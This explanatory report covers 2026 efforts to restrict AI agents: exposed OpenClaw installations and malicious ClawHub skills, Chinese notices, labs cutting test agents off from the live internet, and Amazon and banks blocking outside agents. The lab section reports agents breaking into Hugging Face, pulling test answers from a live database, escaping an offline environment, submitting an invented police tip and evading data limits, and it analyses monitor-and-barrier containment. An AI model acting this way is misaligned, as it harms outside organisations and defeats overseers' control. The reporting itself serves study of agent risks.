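In early February SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security, scanned the internet for OpenClaw control panels. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the scan found 40,214 installations on 28,663 internet addresses. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the addresses were in 76 countries and that 12,812 installations, about 32% of the total, had flaws that could let a stranger run commands on the machine. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that 63% were vulnerable, and SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%. The 63% figure may include less serious flaws.

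Later counts are much larger. Ruan cites SecurityScorecard for more than 135,000 exposed installations. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a notice to the university's own users, puts the number above 340,000 but attributes it only to public monitoring data. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats reports of about 500,000 in late March, of which 15,000 were directly open to attack through known flaws. Different people produced these counts by different methods, so they can't be read as a trend, and none measures break-ins. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the installations in its February scan to earlier breach activity.

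*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories, which are formal reports of flaws in the code, between 31 January and 15 April. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, and another 150 arrived in the second half of February while the maintainers were still fixing the first batch. Heavy scrutiny produces more reports, so the total doesn't prove that OpenClaw is less secure than unexamined software.

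Much of the exposure came from default settings. Older versions of the gateway accepted connections from any address unless the user changed this, and few people change a setting they don't know about. The maintainers therefore have some influence over everyone who installs updates, even though they can't recall any copies. They have used this influence only in part. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, made installation easier but left the sandbox, a sealed-off area for running untrusted code, off by default.

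### Malicious skills

Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January and disclosed on 1 February that somebody was planting malicious skills there. Its first report counted 341, according to *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026). By 5 February another team had traced at least 1,184 to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The skills stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data. The attackers gave them names that resembled those of popular skills and inflated their download counts, which is another reason to be careful with download figures. They needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

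The share of skills that were malicious is less well established than the number that attackers uploaded. *SoK* (2026) puts the share at 36.8%, but 1,184 malicious skills would be about a fifth of the 5,700 skills that *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) counts on ClawHub, and less than 4% of the 33,399 that Xiong and Zhang found for March.

ClawHub responded by having the skills scanned by VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus programs. The OpenClaw project warned that this was "not a silver bullet". Xiong and Zhang later tested VirusTotal and two other scanners whose results appeared on ClawHub. Two reviewers read 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and, after settling their disagreements, flagged 69 as deserving a closer look. The percentages below are weighted to represent the 276 skills from which the 180 were drawn.

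| Scanner | Skills the reviewers flagged that it also flagged | Its flags that the reviewers agreed with | Skills the reviewers cleared that it also cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads the skill | 61% | 67% | 81% |
| Static analysis, which checks files without running them | 22% | 75% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 51% | 85% |

Even the most sensitive scanner missed about 40% of the skills that worried the reviewers, and the reviewers flagged 24% of the skills that had passed all three scanners. But the reviewers flagged skills for any definite concern about privacy, money or similar stakes, not only for malice. The pool was also a small and unusual part of the registry, because Xiong and Zhang could use only skills whose files they could match exactly to an archived copy.

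Other users don't provide much of a check either. In June, 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills whose text Xiong and Zhang could read, 85% contained signs of at least one sensitive capability, most often running commands or reaching the network. Harmless skills can need these capabilities too, as a skill for checking train times has to reach the network, so a reviewer can't identify dangerous skills by looking only for powerful permissions.

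### What Chinese authorities did

On 10 March China's national computer emergency response team publicly warned that OpenClaw's default security settings were "extremely fragile" (China Daily, 2026). The next day Bloomberg reported that state-owned companies and government agencies, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing it on office computers (reproduced in The Star, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*, 2026). Some notices banned certain employees from installing the software, even on personal phones that used the company's network, while others required only prior approval. Several organisations told staff to report existing installations for checks and possible removal.

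The public warning is well documented, but the notices are less certain. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people, and two government bodies did not immediately answer its questions. Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*).

Official advice to everyone else was milder and based on the assumption that people would keep using the agent. In guidelines published on 22 March, the response team and an industry association told individuals to keep OpenClaw off their everyday work computers and run it on a separate or isolated machine (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). They also asked cloud companies to assess the security of what they hosted.

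Some Chinese local governments offered support for OpenClaw. In *China's OpenClaw push*, Cheng (2026) counted six districts that published draft subsidy packages within one week in March, though Beijing and Shanghai offered nothing specific to OpenClaw. Longgang District in Shenzhen proposed paying up to 40% of a firm's spending on an OpenClaw project, capped at 2 million yuan (about $290,000) a year, in its consultation draft *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*. Wuxi Municipal People's Government (2026) described up to three years of free office space for one-person start-ups.

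Another Shenzhen district, Futian, was already using a local version of OpenClaw in its offices. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that it checks documents for health permits and gives staff an opinion within minutes, while a manual check could take a working day. The article relies on the district and its supplier, so it may overstate the time saved.

The subsidies and the notices conflict less than they seem to, because the central authorities were keeping an unvetted agent away from sensitive machines while the districts were paying for uses they could supervise. China's example therefore shows that a state can restrict agents in institutions it owns without giving up the industry. It is much weaker evidence that a state could stop private citizens from running OpenClaw at home, because the Chinese government doesn't seem to have tried.

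There is little evidence on compliance. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that people on Chinese resale sites began charging to uninstall the software, so some users wanted it removed. But Bloomberg gave no count of removals, and a bank employee who deletes OpenClaw at work can still run it at home.

### Refusing the model

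OpenClaw needs a language model to work, and most people don't run a large one at home. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can close a customer's account or refuse requests from software it recognises.

A ban on a different agent suggests how well this might work. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from using its models, including through its programming agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* describes a Financial Times investigation that found large Chinese firms using it anyway. Ant gave employees accounts linked to its Singapore business, and ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* adds that Anthropic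 now checks signs such as a computer's time zone and tries to block services that relay requests. The investigation looked at firms that evaded the ban, so it doesn't show how many others gave up or bought something else. Ordinary OpenClaw users also lack some of these firms' options, such as getting accounts through a Singapore subsidiary.

An easier option for that user is to switch models. Developers have adapted OpenClaw to work with DeepSeek's open-weight models, and downloaded copies of those models would still work even if DeepSeek closed every account. *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI* (Lo, 2026) argues that cutting non-Americans off from Anthropic's latest models only draws attention to the Chinese alternatives.

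If every closed provider refused to let agents use a new ability, users of open-weight models would still get it once those models caught up. The refusals would do nothing about abilities that open-weight models already had. Refusal is probably least useful against everyday tasks, such as checking in for a flight or sorting email, which account for most use and don't require the best model. It could matter much more for a rare and dangerous skill, such as breaking into well-defended computers, because a delay gives defenders time to repair their systems.

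Refusing people access to a good model can also make accidents more likely. Shanghai Jian Qiao University warned that OpenClaw's errors, such as deleting important files, are especially noticeable with small or old models. If someone who loses access switches to a model that fits on a home computer, their agent may be less able to do deliberate harm but more likely to delete the wrong folder.

### Hosts, registries and employers

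Many users rent a server for OpenClaw rather than run it at home. Fortune (2026) names Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu among the Chinese cloud providers that adopted it or a version of it, and several companies offered one-click installation. A host can shut down a server or refuse to offer the software, but its customers can move to another host or to a spare laptop. Hosts can probably do more good by choosing safe default settings. If the one-click version accepts commands only from its owner, thousands of people who know nothing about network security get a safer agent without doing anything. This condition on use requires cooperation from a few large companies, which have their own reasons to avoid a scandal.

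ClawHub can remove skills, require publishers to prove their identity or make new accounts wait longer to publish. Attackers could still share skills elsewhere, since a skill is little more than a text file, but they would lose the registry's audience. ClawHub could also have people review the most popular skills, because the top 1% of its 65,000 listings account for 21% of downloads. If a skill takes half an hour to read, two people could review those 650 or so in about a month. The top tenth, which account for 47% of downloads, would take them about nine months. They would have to review a skill again whenever its author changed it, and a malicious skill could harm many people before it became popular enough to be reviewed.

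Employers can forbid OpenClaw on the machines and accounts they manage, as the Chinese notices did. Advice elsewhere has often stopped short of a ban. The Chinese University of Hong Kong told its users to treat the risks with serious caution. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) mentions real productivity benefits and directs readers to a case study on deploying the agent responsibly. An employer that objects to one agent may still accept another. Alibaba reportedly ordered staff to stop using Claude Code, while its cloud business embraced OpenClaw. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, likened OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing a product based on it.

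An employer's ban is also hard to enforce on equipment the employer doesn't own, and the March Ipsos poll found that many workers use AI their employer doesn't pay for. The ban can still protect customer records and payment systems, which matter most to the employer, if the employer keeps them on machines where staff can't install software. An agent on an employee's own laptop can then draft emails or summarise public reports, but it can't reach the bank's accounts.

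### The sites an agent visits

An OpenClaw user can replace almost everything on their side of the connection. If one company refuses to supply a model, server or skill, another may agree. But the user can't replace the site at the other end, because an agent can move money out of a particular bank account only if that bank accepts the instruction. The bank can refuse without knowing which model produced the instruction or where the software is running, but it needs some way to tell the agent from the customer, which is difficult when the agent uses the customer's own browser and password.

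## AI laboratories that cut their own models off from the live internet

AI laboratories run agents too, sometimes more than a thousand at once, to train and test new models. A laboratory owns the model, the scaffolding and the computers, and no customer is waiting for the agents to finish a task, so it should be able to restrict its agents more easily than anyone else. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both took agents off the live internet during some of this work, after agents had broken into other people's systems.

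### Incidents during tests

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had removed the models' usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside a sandbox, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents obtained solutions to their test from a live database, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

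Anthropic began reviewing the records of its tests on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. A week later, it disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, in incidents going back to April. An error in another company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. One of the models stopped after concluding that the system it had entered wasn't part of the exercise. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that none of the affected organisations had noticed the access before Anthropic contacted them.

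The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a different kind of case on 4 August, in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The institute found 19 instances in which Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried an attack, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident of its own and acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of such severe misbehaviour.

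The models in the July cases were running without some of their normal safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how a customer's assistant behaves. Later disclosures included more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes models that submitted real forms, ran commands on somebody else's server and got around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic called the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

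In one of these cases, which involved no break-in, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip on 18 July about an unsolved homicide. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody passed it on, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, and the department called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

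### What each laboratory stopped

| Date in 2026 | Laboratory | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic | Stops all cybersecurity evaluations |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reports a two-week pause in some training |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Pauses frontier training after a model gets out of its offline environment |
| 1 October | OpenAI | Resumes frontier training |
| 9 October | Anthropic | Announces that it has ended live access for all internal evaluations |
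| 23 October | OpenAI | Announces that frontier training takes place without live access |
| 18 November | OpenAI | Restates that policy |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards success, so a model that will work as an agent needs somewhere to browse and click. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that the company was still holding back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. OpenAI started that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused some training that summer, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic's reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before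 returning to their previous work.

OpenAI had already moved its most advanced models to an offline copy of the web before it paused training in September. According to the company's statement, which ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces in full, it removed live access before the incident of 20 September. On that day a model escaped the offline environment and reached another company's chatbot, so OpenAI paused training. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer.

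Agents in OpenAI's offline copy still have browsers, coding tools and applications, but each may communicate only with other approved agents. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most testing.

The two companies' restrictions differ in what they cover:

| Stage | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No live internet for frontier models | Fixes or removes tasks that reward getting around restrictions |
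| Internal evaluation | Mostly offline | No live internet until safeguards prove reliable |
| Employees' own use | Monitors every use that involves tools | Plans to move agents to central, isolated machines |
| Products sold to customers | Still connected | Still connected |

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says customers are treated differently because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. That is a sensible reason, but a finished model can still do things on a live site that its developer didn't intend. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale when it wrote to the Philadelphia police, and Mythos 5 obtained data that the provider charges for while an Anthropic researcher was using it for work. Products have other protections, such as software that blocks misuse, so development and customer use aren't equivalent, but the boundary between them is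 less clear than the table suggests.

The customer products are also where internet access earns the labs money. But for much of training, an offline copy of the web seems to be the kind of close substitute that Barnett and colleagues say makes a technology easy to restrict.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that it had planned to release in October and that customers might have bought. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Holding it back is better evidence of restraint under commercial pressure than the offline copy is, although OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so its customers still had a product.

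### What working offline costs

A mock online shop can't reproduce every odd thing that a real one does, so an agent trained only on mock shops may do worse when a payment page fails halfway through. OpenAI acknowledges that live access is useful for teaching browsing, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*.

A model trained entirely on mock sites, where nothing it does can hurt anyone, might be more likely to mistake real systems for a simulation. Claude made this mistake in one of Anthropic's July incidents, according to Fortune. Nobody has shown that offline training makes it more common, but developers would need to test for this before relying on such training to produce careful agents.

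Combining practice copies of websites with live internet access is also risky. An unreleased Anthropic model had a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real one after the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Without a live connection, the same error would have had no effect. But some problems appear only on live sites, so a company that moves all its evaluations offline may learn about them later, from its customers.

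On 18 August, OpenAI attributed "great cost and delays" to its higher security standards. Fortune (2026) reported the same day that the new controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training. If those parts made up 60% of a run's computing, the whole run would need 12% more, and a ten-week run on the same computers would take a little over eleven weeks. Experts also told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total, though they covered different work.

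In September, an OpenAI security engineer who posts anonymously on X complained that almost everything he wrote drew five to ten replies telling the company to just unplug its models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports his answer that training uses many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers keep building and changing the training environments. Each change can open a gap that someone then has to find.

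Full isolation would be far more burdensome than what OpenAI has done. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that a company doing this alone would gain enough safety to justify the burden.

Part of his objection doesn't apply to OpenAI's arrangement, which restricts what the agents can reach and doesn't require researchers to move to Iowa. The company kept some outside connections for measuring performance, keeping logs and checking identities. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now. When OpenAI had teams of its strongest agents look for ways out, they found flaws in almost every service that still had some access,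 but no route that they could easily exploit while hiding from the company's monitors.

Again, how much a company achieves by acting alone depends on the harm it wants to prevent. Suppose five laboratories each cause four break-ins a year. If one of them isolates its agents completely, the total falls from 20 to 16, and four organisations are spared a break-in even if the other laboratories change nothing. If the company instead fears a single catastrophe that any of the five might cause, isolating one laboratory leaves most of the danger in place, and Adler's doubt is much harder to answer. In either case most of the benefit goes to outsiders, so a company that counts only its own gains will do too little.

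### How much the offline copy protects

OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) concludes from the Hugging Face case that a sandbox alone isn't enough to contain a very capable model. OpenAI now combines limits on what the agent may do, separation from the underlying computer, a barrier around the whole cluster of machines, and monitoring by other AI models.

Using monitors as well as barriers makes unnoticed escapes rarer, but how much rarer depends on whether the two tend to fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets past the barriers in one attempt out of 100 and the monitors miss one escape in 20. If the two failures are independent, an agent escapes unnoticed once in 2,000 attempts. But an agent clever enough to get past the barriers may also be better at hiding. If the monitors miss half of the escapes, an agent escapes unnoticed once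 in 200 attempts. The real numbers will change with each new model, which is presumably why OpenAI has reserved computing power for continuous attacks on its own defences.

In July, OpenAI used new monitoring to replay situations in which an internal model had misbehaved. The monitors caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and reviewers judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Anthropic ran a similar check in October on tools for detecting and blocking unsafe behaviour, and the tools stopped every case it had reported, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Both results are encouraging, but the tests used cases the developers already knew about, so they don't show what the tools would miss in new ones.

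### Why both companies did it

Anthropic announced its decision on 9 October and OpenAI announced its own two weeks later, which is the order InfoCom gives. OpenAI's models were already training offline on 20 September, so OpenAI can't have got the idea from Anthropic's October announcement, though it could have copied the decision to publish. OpenAI may also have influenced Anthropic, because it had described its training environment as internet-free when it announced its pause in late September.

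The incidents explain the timing better. Anthropic opened its review three days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and kept finding cases as it widened the search from cybersecurity tests to other work. OpenAI had its own breach in July and a leak in September. The two companies train similar agents in similar ways and found similar problems, and both chose the obvious remedy of cutting their models off from the live internet.

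Political pressure probably came too late to have started these restrictions. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government sites, and IANS reports that a White House directive to secure AI systems followed Anthropic's disclosures. The directive therefore can't have caused the decisions Anthropic had already reported. But the directive and the bills that lawmakers drafted after the Hugging Face breach might have encouraged OpenAI to make its own practice public.

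Liability is harder to judge, because a company whose agents break into a stranger's computers has reason to worry about lawsuits but may not want to discuss them in public. In the two-firm game, the liability needed to keep a firm offline depends on what it would earn by connecting. If a live connection adds little to training, even a modest chance of paying damages could be enough. This would also help explain why neither company disconnected its products, which carry the same risk but bring in a great deal of revenue.

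The October decisions show that one company's disclosure can lead another to look for the same fault. The other laboratory might never have looked if OpenAI had kept quiet about what happened in July. The decisions don't show that rivals can agree to hold back, because each laboratory had reasons to act whether or not the other did.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The laboratories had also begun to talk about slowing down together. By 1 September OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier, though Axios noted that neither was stopping. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders.

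Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

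Zuckerberg's answer is reasonable if every laboratory can be trusted to delay a dangerous model on its own. But a company deciding alone also has to guess how much business it will lose while it waits. Amodei's second step would reduce that worry, but it depends on everyone who matters joining in, and Musk's three words didn't commit xAI to anything. The first step is much easier to take because a laboratory can admit evaluators without slowing down, which may be why it was the one a rival matched.

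### Conditions for reconnecting

Both companies describe their restrictions as temporary. Anthropic will restore live access to internal evaluations once it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* says the company must be confident that it can control and track what its agents do. OpenAI will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards justify wider access. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports a similar condition for most of the company's evaluations.

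These conditions don't specify a required number of test runs without an escape, an acceptable rate of missed warnings or a date. ETV Bharat remarks that OpenAI hasn't explained when or how the improvements will come. The vagueness is defensible, since a threshold that suits one model may be far too lax for the next. But a company under pressure to catch up with a rival could decide that its safeguards were good enough, and outsiders would have no agreed standard for challenging that decision.

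OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. This documentation would be modelled on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that AI is harder to assess than an aircraft. It has included its large-scale attacks on its own defences in the evidence. Its internal safety group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

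All of those reviewers are part of OpenAI's organisation, and there are practical reasons to want outside reviewers too. The organisations that Anthropic's models entered in the spring hadn't noticed, and Philadelphia's police took the false tip for ordinary spam. People outside a laboratory often can't tell that its agents have reached them, so someone has to look at the laboratory's records to check whether it is keeping a promise to hold those agents offline.

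Anthropic has said that it plans to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents and the one at the UK institute. Such a review can establish what went wrong, but to check whether an offline policy still holds, evaluators would need continuing access to the training environment, including the right to test its barriers and see which outside connections remain. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do this if their agreements with the laboratories allowed it and they could publish findings that a laboratory disliked.

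## Shops, airlines and banks that shut out outside agents

An outside agent can buy something for a customer only if the shop lets it. In the autumn of 2026 some of the largest American businesses refused. Amazon blocked Meta's new assistant in September, Delta Air Lines confirmed in October that it doesn't let other companies' services book its flights, and several big banks said that outside agents couldn't move their customers' money. These firms compete hard for customers, so their refusals count against the argument that competition pushes agents onto the open internet.

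### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose built-in assistant can sign in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. In a cease-and-desist letter dated 31 October, Amazon (2025) said that Perplexity had earlier bought goods through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult for customers, and had agreed to stop unless the two companies came to terms. Amazon said it found Comet operating in its store in August. It sued in November.

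The suit relied on laws against hacking, chiefly the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids entering a computer without authorisation. Comet had its users' permission, but Amazon argued that it needed Amazon's as well, and that Perplexity had hidden what Comet was doing. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence for Amazon's view. She ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from shopping on Amazon and to delete the data it had collected, according to The Decoder's *Amazon gets court order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. She refused Perplexity's request that Amazon put up a $1 billion bond, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. The Ninth Circuit appeals court then suspended her order while it considered the case.

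On 4 August the Ninth Circuit reversed the order, basing its reasoning on how Comet works. When a user asks for an item on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes this description from the opinion. The judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, and that the assistant was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose customers to criminal charges for using an agent.

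*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) stresses that the judges ruled only on what "access" means in the federal law and its California counterpart. In a footnote, they left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit let the ruling stand on 10 September.

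Amazon then turned to contract law. Its amended complaint of 21 September also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). But IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's conditions on agents are addressed to its users, not to companies such as Perplexity. This weakens the contract claim, because the person most plainly in breach is the customer, whom Amazon presumably doesn't want to sue.

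*Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a judge cut back the new complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. Where an assistant runs could matter a great deal after the August ruling. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's analysis on his blog, thinks the ruling gives courts reason to look closely at what the supplier does for its users. If the supplier did enough, it would become the one accessing the site, though nobody has yet settled how much is enough. An assistant that browsed from the supplier's servers would probably be closer to that threshold than one that browsed from the customer's laptop.

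### Amazon's block on Muse

The August ruling meant that Perplexity had probably not broken the hacking laws, but it didn't stop Amazon from turning agents away. Since 4 March, Amazon's rules have required agents to identify themselves, forbidden them to pose as ordinary users and set out when they must leave, according to the Czech portal Volný.

On 8 September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, fill in forms and send email. A week later it was the top free app in Apple's American app store. Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse out of its store, and Meta declined. On 20 September, people who sent Muse to Amazon began to see a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the store's conditions. Amazon had lost in the Ninth Circuit less than seven weeks earlier. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping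 AI agent* (2026).

Amazon complains that Meta never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' passwords. It also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that Muse asks the user before taking sensitive steps, and that a second agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends online.

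Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon says it follows the same rule with its own Buy for Me, which buys from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers, identifies itself and lets brands opt out. But an opt-out implies that Amazon may start buying from a site before anyone there has agreed, which is what it objects to Meta doing.

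### Delta and the banks

JPMorgan Chase gave the fullest explanation of any bank for blocking outside agents. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts on 13 October that letting in just any outside agent was too risky for clients and the bank, and warned that there could be thousands of rogue agents. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that the bank confirmed the same day that it was already blocking outside agents.

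| Firm | What it refuses | What agents may read | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Bookings through other companies' services, and unauthorised automation | Not stated | Not stated |
| JPMorgan Chase | Logins with a customer's password, and payments | Some data, such as balances, through Plaid or a similar company | Danger to customers and the bank |
| Citi | Logins and transactions | Limited data, through certain approved providers | Not stated |
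| Bank of America | Payments that no human has authorised | Not stated | Nobody has settled who is liable |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents | Not stated | Control over authentication and customers' experience |

Volný relays Delta's position from a spokeswoman's short statement in October. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* and The Paypers (2026) cover the financial firms. Bank of America is setting a condition on agents more than refusing them. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said on 14 October that the bank was working with AI providers to make sure a human authorises money leaving an account. JPMorgan says it eventually wants secure connections for agents, but has given no date.

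Little of this blocking responds to known losses. IBTimes UK cautions that reports about agents in bank accounts don't show that unauthorised transfers are widespread. Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, said his firm wasn't blocking many agents. Morgan Stanley blocks them too, and a person familiar with the bank said it hadn't seen rogue agents in its systems. The firms acted while few of their customers had an agent, so the blocks annoyed hardly anybody.

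### Telling an agent from a customer

A site's terms of use can forbid agents. This gives the site grounds to close an account or sue, but it doesn't stop an agent from loading a page.

A site can also ask agents to identify themselves. Browsers send a short label with each request that names the software, and an agent can put its own name there. Any program can send any label, so a stronger method is for the agent's maker to sign each request cryptographically. The site can then check the signature against a key the maker has published. This lets the site allow one agent to compare prices but not pay, and refuse another altogether.

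When a visitor doesn't identify itself, a site has to rely on bot detection, which uses signals such as the speed and pattern of requests to estimate whether the visitor is a program. Many sites buy bot detection from companies such as Cloudflare, whose computers sit between a site and its visitors and can block a program before it reaches the site. A change in such a company's default settings can affect many sites at once.

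Bot detectors miss some agents and flag some people. Suppose 1% of signed-in visits come from agents, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of visits by people. Out of 10,000 visits, it flags 90 by agents and 99 by people, so more than half of the flagged visits are by people. A shop that blocked every flagged visit would lose good customers. A bank can ask a flagged visitor for a code from the customer's phone, but a customer who wants the agent to get in may supply it.

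Shared passwords make outside agents harder to shut out. A password proves only that a visitor knows it, so a customer who gives it to an agent removes the main way to tell the two apart. The password also gives the agent access to the whole account, even if the customer only wanted it to check a balance. Open banking, in which a customer authorises a bank to share data with another company, handles both problems better. The agent gets the balance from a company such as Plaid, through a connection that doesn't allow payments. The bank also knows which company is asking and can cut it off without locking out the customer.

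### Why firms refuse

Firms talk mostly about security in public, but liability is also a real problem for them. If an agent sends $3,000 to the wrong person, the customer can say that nobody approved the payment, and the bank can say that the customer handed over the password. JPMorgan has told customers who authorise outside agents that liability might pass to them. Meta offers free cover for problems with Muse's purchases, up to $1,000 a claim, which is ample for a pair of shoes but could leave most of the loss uncovered if an agent emptied a savings account.

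The firms also have revenue to protect. Amazon sold about $68 billion of advertising in 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Amazon-Perplexity Lawsuit Heralds Start of Shop-Bot Wars*. An agent that looks for the best deal has no reason to favor the brand that paid for the top position. Perplexity replied to the lawsuit that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see the advertisements.

For banks, the equivalent is cheap deposits. Suppose a million customers each keep $5,000 in an account that pays nothing, when another bank pays 4%. Each gives up $200 a year, and their own bank saves $200 million a year by not matching that rate. Many people never get round to moving the money, but an agent could do it overnight. Bank shares came under pressure in September, after Muse topped the download charts, amid worries that agents would move deposits this way.

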